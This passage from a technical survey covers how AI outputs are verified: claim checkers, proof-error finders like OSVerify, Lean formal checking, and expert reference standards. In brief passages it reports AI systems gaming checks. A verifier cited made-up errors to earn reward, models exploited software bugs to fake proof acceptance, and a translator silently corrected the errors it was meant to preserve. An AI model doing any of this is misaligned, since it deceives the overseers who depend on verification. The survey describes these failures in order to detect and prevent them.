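| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 605 | 225 | 60.5% |

A team collecting successful runs to train another agent should prefer the verifier in the top row. It rejects 160 good runs, but only 5 of the 345 it keeps are bad. The same verifier would badly mislead a team that wants to know how often the agent succeeds. That team would do better with the GPT-5.1 version, whose false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out, but only because the agent succeeded at half the tasks. If the agent had succeeded at 10% of them, the GPT-5.1 version would report a success rate of 19.4%.

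Abstention works well when a person can judge the undecided items, or when discarding them does little harm, as with training data. It works less well when the work needs an immediate answer. A VeriCUA pass on a phone task took about 97 seconds, compared with 60 for the generated script.

Screening a long research report with the cheap grouped version of DeepFact-Eval may save little money if every claim it accepts then goes to the full version. Take a report with 300 claims, 27% of them unsupported. If the error rates on DeepFact-Bench carry over, the grouped version costs $63 and accepts about 230 claims, and checking those with the full version costs another $267. The total of $330 is only slightly less than the $348 for running the full version on every claim, because most claims pass the first check. Running the full version only on the claims that the report's conclusions depend on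 saves more. If those are a fifth of the claims, this costs about $70.

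## Verifiers that look for errors in reasoning and proofs

The verifiers described so far compare an output with something outside it, such as a document, a screenshot or a file. A mathematical proof contains most of what the verifier needs, and the verifier must check whether each step follows from the ones before. One bad step can invalidate the whole proof. As *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, the steps after it may all be locally valid, so a surface reading can miss the error.

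Showing a model the whole proof and asking for a verdict works badly on long arguments. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Asking the same model many times doesn't help much. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judged each solution up to 64 times, and the team rejected the solutions with the most votes against them. With 16 votes per solution, they could reject 41% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. With 64 votes, they could reject 40%. A model probably tends to miss the same flaws each time it reads a proof.

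### Finding an error and confirming one

Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is often much easier than finding it. Nie and colleagues give an example from Hard2Verify, a set of model-written solutions to difficult competition problems. The problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution, which expert annotators had marked valid, wrongly claims that every cut must then run all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. A counterexample is a square whose top half is one piece and whose bottom half is two smaller squares side by side. No three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway up. The rest of the proof relies on the pieces being strips, so it fails. A reader who is shown this error can confirm it with a small drawing, but finding it requires doubting one plausible sentence among many.

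*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) formally requires a critique to come with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique counts as valid only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), was an early system that named specific errors. It pointed out bugs in model-written code to human reviewers. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but CriticGPT also invented bugs that the reviewers had to filter out. False alarms were a bigger problem with research papers. The best model tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of its error reports were correct.

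Newer systems use a second model for the filtering. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a verifier to match experts' scores for proofs. They noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing made-up errors. So they trained a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the issues in a critique exist and justify the score. Adding its ratings to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better critiques.

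Shao and colleagues then used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof. The meta-verifier assessed each critique that reported a problem several times over, and a majority of these assessments had to confirm the critique. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no critique was confirmed, the proof got full marks. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

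Nie and colleagues compared how well verifiers judge whole solutions and how well they judge proposed errors. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a verifier gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether a proposed error was real and serious. However, people had labelled the solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, had labelled the proposed errors. Mistakes shared by both models would raise gpt-oss-120b's score, so 0.90 may be too high. A fairer test is whether checking proposed errors leads to better verdicts on whole solutions.

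### The one-sided objective

Nie and colleagues built the verifier OSVerify on this idea, for situations where models produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them. Unlike claims in a research report, which are mostly true, most attempts at an open problem fail, so a verifier could reach high accuracy by rejecting everything.

Nie and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of error differently. They set a limit on the share of valid solutions that the verifier may reject, and within that limit it should reject as many invalid ones as possible:

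maximise TNR, subject to FNR ≤ the chosen limit

TNR, the true negative rate, is the verifier's specificity, and FNR, the false negative rate, is its false rejection rate. If experts read everything the verifier passes, the number of solutions they read for each valid one they receive is:

reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the share of candidates that are valid. Suppose p is 5% and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are valid, and the verifier accepts 47.5 of them on average. With a TNR of 40%, it also accepts 570 of the 950 invalid candidates, so the experts read 617.5 solutions to find 47.5 valid ones, or 13 for each valid one. With a TNR of 80%, it accepts only 190 invalid candidates, and the experts read 5 solutions for each valid one. Without a verifier, they would read 20.

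The limit on false rejections matters because a bad verifier can look good when judged only by the number of reviews. With a verifier that rejected 95% of invalid solutions, experts would need only 2.9 reviews per valid result, even if it also rejected half of the valid solutions. The benefit also depends on how rare valid solutions are. If p falls to 1%, experts using the verifier with a TNR of 80% must read about 22 solutions for each valid one.

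### How OSVerify works

OSVerify uses one set of model calls to look for errors and another to rule on them:

1. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. It stops when a part is too simple to divide or at a set depth, which was two rounds of splitting in the main tests. A long solution yields up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters.
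2. For each piece, a "proposer" model reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists possible errors. For each error it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and say how the error affects the conclusion.
3. The system merges identical errors.
4. A "validator" model takes one proposed error at a time, again with the full solution in view. It rules the error not real, minor or substantial, and it does this 16 times.
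5. The system finds the error with the most "substantial" votes and rejects the solution if those votes reach a threshold. One confirmed error is enough.

Under the instructions, the proposer should flag a doubtful step that the proof depends on, since the validator will check it again. The validator, by contrast, should treat wrongly failing a solution as worse than missing an error, and should require a counterexample to satisfy every assumption of the claim it is meant to refute.

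The validator has to be strict about which objections it upholds, because each false one is another chance to reject a valid solution. On Hard2Verify, the proposer reported 672 errors across 200 solutions, or about 3.4 each. If a valid solution received four false objections and the validator had an independent 2% chance of upholding each, it would reject about 8% of such solutions.

Whether a gap counts as substantial depends on the purpose. For research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues accepted expert sketches, so a missing argument was minor if the solution gave a coherent route to the result and nothing showed that the route failed. For Hard2Verify, they applied the standard of a rigorous olympiad solution, under which a missing argument of any difficulty was substantial. Developers of such a verifier have to write this policy down, because the same gap can pass under one standard and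 fail under the other.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives its second stage much less power to dismiss objections. The method rewrites a proof as separate components and checks each one. The second stage may dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies the supposedly missing reasoning, and it may not question the first checker's mathematics. This removes objections caused by errors in the rewriting, but not objections that are simply wrong. When Nie and colleagues added their own validator to this method on Hard2Verify, the combination rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions within a 5% limit on false rejections, compared with 89.6% for voting.

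### How well OSVerify performs

The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to research problems that mathematicians set for the First Proof project.

| Method and model | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
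|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, gpt-oss-120b | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| Voting, gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify, gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve itself. If one candidate in twenty were valid, then at the FirstProof-Eval rates for gpt-oss-120b, experts would review 13.8 candidates per valid result with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. The last two methods would cut the experts' work by about a third compared with voting, but most of the candidates they review would still be wrong.

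OSVerify uses many tokens, about 187,000 per solution on Hard2Verify, nearly half of them for validation. Its lead is not only due to using more tokens, since at about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, it rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%.

The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they tested. In a separate experiment, they set the threshold beforehand using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target of wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected a solution only if all 16 votes marked the same error as substantial. It caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting could not reject any solutions under the same rule. They did not run this experiment on the research problems, where a 5% limit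 among 35 valid solutions allows only one wrongful rejection.

The team trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. Any error proposed against a valid solution counted as not substantial. For invalid solutions, the untrained validator judged each proposed error five times using the reference answer, and the team kept those it judged substantial at least three times. During training, the validator had no reference answer and received a reward whenever its ruling matched the label. This let the team train it without asking experts to rule on each error. Checking individual errors in this way improved the rejection rate on Putnam100 from 84.8% to 89.6%.

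Training helped far more on Putnam100 than on the other benchmarks, and it slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify. The gain on Putnam100 may be larger because the training data included other Putnam solutions. The validator may also have learned to tell official solutions from model-written ones by their style, since every valid solution in Putnam100 is official and every invalid one came from a model. FirstProof-Eval mixes human and model-written solutions, and the gain of only 4.3 points there is probably a better guide to how much training would help on new research problems.

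Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed, and the main results survived revision. This is strong evidence that OSVerify can find errors that matter to specialists. The paper doesn't report how many flags the experts dismissed, so it is unclear how often OSVerify raises false alarms. The review also shows a limit of accept-or-reject verdicts, since a proof with a real mistake may need repair rather than rejection.

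OSVerify has also helped to produce new mathematics. It was the verifier for a problem-solving agent that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory linking several areas of number theory and geometry. Experts confirmed the proofs. OSVerify also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

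### Requiring support for every step

OSVerify passes a solution unless it can confirm an error, whereas the method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) passes a proof only if an agent can justify every step.

The agent breaks the proof into small deductions and rewrites each one in more detail. It must separate what comes from the proof, what comes from outside results, and what is routine logic. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source, and the agent must check that the theorem applies. A step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" when nothing is missing. To mark a step "flawed", the agent must show a specific fault, such as a false statement, and a second look must confirm it. The proof passes only when every step is verified. The check ends in rejection after a confirmed flaw or five attempts in a row without progress.

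Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof, running each method three times. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

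The agent caught every invalid proof, including one that all the other methods accepted. It also rejected three valid proofs, which relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, the definition of a positive semi-definite matrix allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would have broken the argument, but experts assume that the matrices in question have none.

These results give little reason to prefer the elaborate method. Reading sentence by sentence without the rules about sources also produced 18 correct verdicts out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when given a single request to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen discussions of these public problems during training. That is plausible and, if true, means this set of proofs cannot show which method is best.

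*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that writes and verifies proofs. In early versions, the same model did both jobs and often accepted its own mistakes, even when the two jobs ran in separate calls. The released system gives the verifier only the problem and the finished proof, and it can use different models for the two jobs.

QED's verifier begins with structural checks, which take less compute than checking each step. It compares the theorem with the original problem word by word, because the prover sometimes makes the problem easier without flagging the change, for instance by adding an assumption. It then checks that the proof is complete, that each cited source contains the theorem attributed to it, that the parts of the argument fit together, and that the proof meets any extra rules experts have set. The verifier checks a proof step by step only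 if it passes all of these checks.

An and colleagues ran QED on 18 research projects. In one configuration, the verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. They call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. They don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

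Perfect scores on such small samples are weak evidence. A verifier that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten in a set of ten about 6% of the time. If one in ten of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, 17 out of 17 would be confirmed correct about 17% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because several proofs in each set address the same problem, so they are not independent tests.

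Some researchers rely on a verifier's verdicts after even less checking. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI systems on 398 theorems from theoretical computer science, and a proof counts as correct if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges pass it. To test the judges, one of the paper's authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is reassuring, but the review didn't cover rejected proofs, which also affect the scores.

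Checking every step can also take more compute than it is worth. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a verifier that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of justified steps and either certifies it or declines. On graduate-level science questions, 87.6% of the certified answers were correct, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers, but the verifier certified only 35% of attempts. The team then used the same number of output tokens to ask the model each question eight times and kept the answers with the most agreement. At the same 35% coverage, 82.9% were correct. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study does not show which method is better.

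In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before any judge saw the steps, because the system had failed to write them in the required form, so the verifier's refusal to certify often did not reflect the quality of the reasoning. Certified answers were more reliable than the reasoning chains behind them. Outside models accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified chains, though no human or formal check established which were sound.

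### What a formal proof checker settles

A model judge may accept a bad step that sounds plausible, but formal proof checkers remove most of this uncertainty. The best known is Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone must still check that this statement means the same thing as the original mathematics, which is usually called checking faithfulness. The paper also warns that models can exploit bugs in the surrounding software to make a proof look accepted when the kernel has not properly checked it.

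*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. One plausible translation into Lean omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false, since an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Another reverses the order of the quantifiers, so the statement becomes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of the second version, and a later proof could cite it as if it were the real theorem.

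A translator can also repair a mistake that the verifier was supposed to find, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". In an evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, experts judged 2% of the translations of correct steps unfaithful, but 19% of the translations of incorrect steps (22 of 117). In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices did not match. Lean would not compile the faithful translation, so the system kept revising it until it had fixed the error, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A tool that checks only whether the translated steps are provable would miss these errors.

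### Checking that the formal statement is the right one

Most projects use a language model to check whether a theorem's formal translation is faithful. *LeanMarathon* (2026) does this before proving begins, to avoid wasting effort on the wrong theorem. A reviewer agent compares the original theorem, its write-up in the project plan and the Lean version, including their assumptions and definitions.

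*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical tests. The work is part of a project to translate a large reference collection of mathematical formulas into Lean. A statement has to pass three kinds of check:

- Meaning: one model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares the two English versions.
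- Numbers: a program picks values for the variables and tests whether the formula holds.
- Vacuity: after the proof is written, a program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, it never depended on what it was meant to prove, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

The table compares the combined checks with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three sets of labelled translations.

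| Statements | Wrong among accepted: combined | Wrong among accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged: combined | Correct but flagged: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate level) | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate level) | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method includes a GPT-5.5 judge and flags a statement if any check fails, so it was almost certain to flag more statements, both correct and wrong, than the judge alone. It therefore accepts fewer wrong statements but raises more false alarms. However, some of these apparent false alarms were justified. Mei and Douglas had experts review the flags, and the experts found defects in 61 Beyond Compilation statements that the dataset labels correct. All 41 statements in that dataset that were labeled correct but failed the numerical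 test had a defect.

Two cases show what the mechanical tests add. In one, the original text listed the zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the translation assumed that their real parts also increased. No list of all the zeros can satisfy that assumption, so anything can be proved from it. The proof compiled and every model judge accepted the translation, but the vacuity check caught the impossible assumption.

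In the other case, the translation was faithful but the original statement was false. According to the statement, a certain error bound held for every suitable function, but in the numerical test the bound failed for the exponential function. The model judges had checked only whether the translation matched the original, which it did.

The mechanical tests also have gaps. The numerical test cannot handle statements about limits or infinite sums, and it may miss an error that affects only a few isolated points. It will also pass a translation that covers a narrower range of cases than the original, because the formula is still true in those cases. The full vacuity test needs a finished proof.

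With formal checking, experts no longer need to follow the proof, however long it is, but they must examine the final statement and the definitions behind it. This is worthwhile when the statement is short and uses definitions that others have already checked. Mei and Douglas's project covered about 1,000 entries in two person-months, with people reviewing the difficult cases. Formal checking is less worthwhile in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean. Yang and colleagues obtained candidate Lean statements for only 221 of their 398 theorems. Those statements compiled and two models judged them faithful, but Yang and colleagues still call them provisional.

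## Building an expert reference standard

The error rates in the earlier sections all depend on the verdicts used as the truth. If the experts behind a reference standard overlook a mistake that the verifier catches, the evaluation counts the catch as a false rejection. A sound procedure for building the standard has six steps:

1. Write down what each label means and what evidence counts, and include a label for items that nobody can decide.
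2. Draw the items by a known rule and record each item's chance of selection.
3. Have at least two experts judge every item without seeing the verifier's verdict or each other's.
4. Pass every difference to an adjudicator, who weighs the evidence and writes down the reasons for the ruling.
5. Let the adjudicator give a third answer when both experts are wrong.
6. Hide some known-answer items among the rest, to measure how reliable the experts are.

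None of the studies below followed every step, and some of their results show what it costs to skip one.

### Defining the labels and the evidence

Huang and colleagues had their experts label each sentence as supported, contradictory, inconclusive or containing nothing to verify. The last category includes headings, opinions and plans. A sentence is supported if sources back every factual element and no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. It is contradictory if even one detail is refuted, and inconclusive if no detail is refuted but at least one lacks clear support.

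Without an "inconclusive" label, experts have to guess when the evidence doesn't settle an item, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the findings. Such items can be common. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) labelled 800 claims that reviewers had made about machine-learning papers, for example that a paper lacks a certain experiment. The labels were "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "not determined". When judged against the manuscript alone, 359 claims (45%) were "not determined".

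The team also labelled the same claims using the authors' discussions with the reviewers, and only 84 were then "not determined". The two sets of labels matched on 175 claims, which the paper treats as a subset with especially reliable labels. But two unrelated sets with the same label frequencies would match on about 163 claims, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.02, so the matches are mostly coincidence. The discussion labels seem to reflect whether the authors conceded the reviewer's point, and the other labels whether the manuscript supports it. Anyone building a reference standard therefore has to decide which evidence counts before labelling starts.

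### Choosing the items

Experts can rarely check everything, so Huang and colleagues directed their effort to claims that mattered and were likely to be wrong. They rated each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's argument fails without it). In their example quotas, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker had flagged were more likely to be drawn:

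chance of drawing a claim = its weight ÷ the sum of the weights at that level

A claim that the checker passed has a weight of 1, and a flagged claim has a higher weight.

Sampling flagged claims more often is a good use of expert time, but it makes errors look more common than they are. Suppose one level has 100 claims, the checker flags 20 of them, and flagged claims have a weight of 3, meaning each is three times as likely to be drawn. If half of the flagged claims and 5% of the others are wrong, the true error rate is 14%. In a small sample, though, about 43% of the claims will be flagged and about 24% will be wrong. Counting each unflagged claim three times brings the estimate back to 14%. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of ordinary test claims were unsupported, which is probably too high for whole reports, but they don't give the weight needed to correct it.

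The flags came from SmolAgents, a research agent that was also one of the verifiers later scored. Oversampling the claims it flags makes its false rejection rate look too high and its false acceptance rate look too low. The scores of any verifier that helps choose the test items need the same correction by weighting.

### Keeping the judgments independent

Experts who have seen the verifier's verdict no longer provide an independent check, because they may defer to it, as some of Rosset and colleagues' annotators may have done. Seeing a colleague's verdict can have the same effect. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, second annotators deferred to the first.

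Agreement between independent experts is useful evidence that they are right, but not proof. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelled data in education research, gives the example of measuring students' engagement by whether they raise their hands. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, but they would all miss the students who are quietly engaged.

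For Peerify, two annotators trained in computer science separately labelled 300 of the claims, with a kappa of about 0.96, which suggests that the guidelines were clear. Their agreed labels matched 90.3% of the labels that the paper calls automated. This is weaker support for automated labelling than it seems, because a person had already settled 40% of the full set of labels drawn from the discussions after the two labelling models disagreed.

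The check can also validate only one of the two sets of labels. If the human labels matched both sets on 90% of the 300 claims, the two sets would have to match each other on at least 240 of those claims, but they match on only 175 of all 800 claims.

### Settling the differences

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 320 of the 800 claims when they read the discussions and on 341 when they read the manuscripts. Factual claims caused about as many disagreements as opinions, perhaps because the models had to find a single detail in a long text.

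For each disagreement, an adjudicator saw the claim, the source material and both labels, with the labels in random order and the models' names removed. The adjudicator could choose either label or give a different one. Neither label was right in 26 of the 320 disagreements (8%) and 35 of the 341 (10%). Forcing a choice between the two would have added 61 wrong labels to the record. Nobody adjudicated the claims on which the models agreed, although two models can easily make the same mistake. A builder can estimate how often that happens by having a random sample of those claims adjudicated too.

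Thomas and colleagues criticise studies that report only that annotators discussed their differences until agreement was high. One teacher may see a hint as good support, while another thinks it gives away the answer. If they talk until they choose the same label, a real ambiguity disappears from the data. Thomas and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were, how the labelling rules developed and how the raters settled their differences. Keeping the original labels also helps, because agreement measured after a discussion mostly reflects the discussion. Recording the reasons for each final decision lets someone who later finds better evidence see what the decision was based on.

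### Medical experts and fact-checkers as adjudicators

The choice of adjudicator can change the reference standard considerably. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Twenty medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked each short section of the answers for errors, and GPT-5 judged the same sections. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudication, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

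General practitioners and fact-checkers who had passed a recruitment platform's skills test adjudicated the same sections separately. The doctors relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to search for published evidence. In the lower rows of the table, the reference standard combines each group's rulings with the labels on which all the first annotators and GPT-5 had agreed.

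| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections ruled to contain an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections ruled free of error | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which two adjudicators split | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement when two judged the same section | 81% | 67% |
| Errors caught by an individual first annotator | 21% | 20% |
| Errors caught by GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5's flags that were right | 90% | 90% |

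Individual annotators missed about four in five errors, and they had all agreed on an error in only six sections. If the reference standard had been made only from sections on which they all agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct, so a builder who skipped adjudication would have rejected a useful verifier.

The gap between the annotators and GPT-5 is somewhat exaggerated. Cecil and Freedman had told the annotators that they need not verify references, whereas the medical adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. GPT-5 also had an advantage because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. In nine fresh runs, GPT-5 typically caught 67% of the errors in the medical experts' standard and 74% of those in the fact-checkers', still far more than an individual annotator caught.

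The medical experts and the fact-checkers agreed on only 73% of the disputed sections. When they disagreed, the medical expert was about twice as likely as the fact-checker to be the one who saw an error. The medical experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, but they found errors in nearly nine sections in ten, and two people who marked errors that often at random would agree about 80% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of sections, including ones that weren't disputed.

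The medical experts' instructions may explain some of the difference. The experts first gave their own verdicts, finding an error in 65% of cases and saying they would need to do research in another 12%. After they read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments, the share of error verdicts rose to 85% and included almost every case that had needed research.

But the form asked for this second verdict "assuming the comments are correct", so the answer shows whether a comment would describe an error if it were true, but not whether it is true. Nearly a quarter of the medical experts' error verdicts depend on this assumption. The experts could also change their first answer after reading the comments, so even the 65% may not be fully independent. A better form would lock the first answer and then ask the expert to check whether the comment is correct.

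Medical training did not by itself make people good at finding errors. Judged against the medical experts' standard, the medical professionals among the first annotators caught 12% of errors, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The groups worked on different sections, so the ranking is uncertain. Only the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, and that requirement may matter more than credentials.

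Adjudicators of any profession should have to cite a published source for any claim that one can settle. Clinical judgment is more useful for deciding how much an error would matter to a patient. If adjudicators still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the item belongs in a "cannot be decided" category or outside the scoring set.

### How the DeepFact experts performed without help

Adjudicators have an advantage because someone has already pointed to a possible problem. Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists do without this help by hiding items with known answers among the claims their experts had to check.

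The experts were PhD students who had published as first authors in the area they were checking. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each expert wrote six research questions about their specialty, and three deep-research systems produced two reports each. The expert then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five experts took part. They received full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

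Most of the known-answer items were real sentences from the reports into which the team had inserted an error. The errors imitated three kinds of mistake that research systems make:

- Mistakes in collecting evidence. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, the team swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
- Mistakes in analysis. "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
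- Mistakes in generalising. The altered sentence about Duolingo learners, described earlier, is one of these.

This method needs little specialist knowledge because the team only has to confirm that its change made the sentence wrong. In the last two examples, the altered sentence also lost the link to its source, which makes the error harder to check but might make an expert suspicious.

The remaining items were correct sentences that each made a narrow claim and cited a source for it. A model and then a person checked that the source supported the sentence.

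The experts got 60.8% of the known-answer items right, or 87 of 143. About a month after the last round of labelling, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the items and explained how each one was made. The experts then agreed with the intended verdict 99.3% of the time, or on all but one item. This is good evidence that the items were valid, but the experts had seen the answers by then, so their agreement doesn't show that they could reasonably have found the errors themselves.

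The experts also judged the ordinary claims a second time, and 92.7% of their verdicts matched their earlier ones. This shows that they were consistent, but they could have made the same mistake twice. The experts could also see the AI verifiers' verdicts and reasons during the second round, so the same arguments may have led them to the same answers.

### What the 60.8% figure means

Of the 143 known-answer items, 120 contained an inserted error and 23 were correct. Someone who called every item unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts' score is therefore a better measure of how readily they accepted false claims than of their general accuracy.

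Huang and colleagues don't say exactly how they scored the experts, who could label a claim "supported", "contradictory" or "inconclusive". They probably counted either negative label as correct for the altered items, since they call those items simply "unsupported" and merge the two negative labels when scoring verifiers. If they required the exact label, an expert who doubted a false claim but chose the wrong negative label would have lost the point, and the experts caught more errors than their score suggests.

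If either label counted, the experts missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 inserted errors, or 28% to 47%. They gave 87 right answers in total. If they accepted all 23 correct items, they caught 64 errors, and if they rejected all 23, they caught 87.

The table shows what three possibilities in this range would imply for ordinary claims, assuming that 27% of those claims are unsupported and that natural errors are as hard to spot as inserted ones.

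| Correct items accepted | Inserted errors caught | Implied accuracy on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 | 87% |
| 20 of 23 | 67 of 120 | 79% |
| 12 of 23 | 75 of 120 | 55% |

All three give the same 60.8% on the known-answer items. For comparison, accepting every ordinary claim would be right 73% of the time. The paper calls this result a "60% ceiling" on expert labels. It shows that well-qualified people with a financial reason to be careful missed at least a quarter of the inserted errors, but not that experts are wrong about 39% of ordinary claims. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only about five experts. The result also applies only to experts working alone, since their score rose to 90.9% over later rounds in which they audited AI verifiers' evidence.

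A known-answer test is much more informative if it reports the two rates separately and contains enough correct items. With only 23 correct items, an expert who accepted 21 could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

### Known-answer tests for agent tasks

Known-answer tests also work for agents that change files or databases, and they can test the verifier directly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, present a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. They wanted to score these against the official verifiers of existing benchmarks, so they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. For each task, they built attempts whose correct verdict they knew in advance:

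- The reference solution must pass.
- Doing nothing must fail.
- A near miss, such as the reference solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong, must fail.
- A harmless variant, such as the reference solution with an extra step that only reads data, must pass.

Each type of attempt exposes a different weakness in a verifier. In one task, the agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The environment came with a placeholder program that always returned the centre of the plate. A verifier written by a coding agent checked only that the answer was a valid position, so it passed an attempt in which the agent had done nothing.

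In another task, an agent serving a bank customer had to record an identity check. The near miss was the same run without that record. A second machine-written verifier accepted this run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation.

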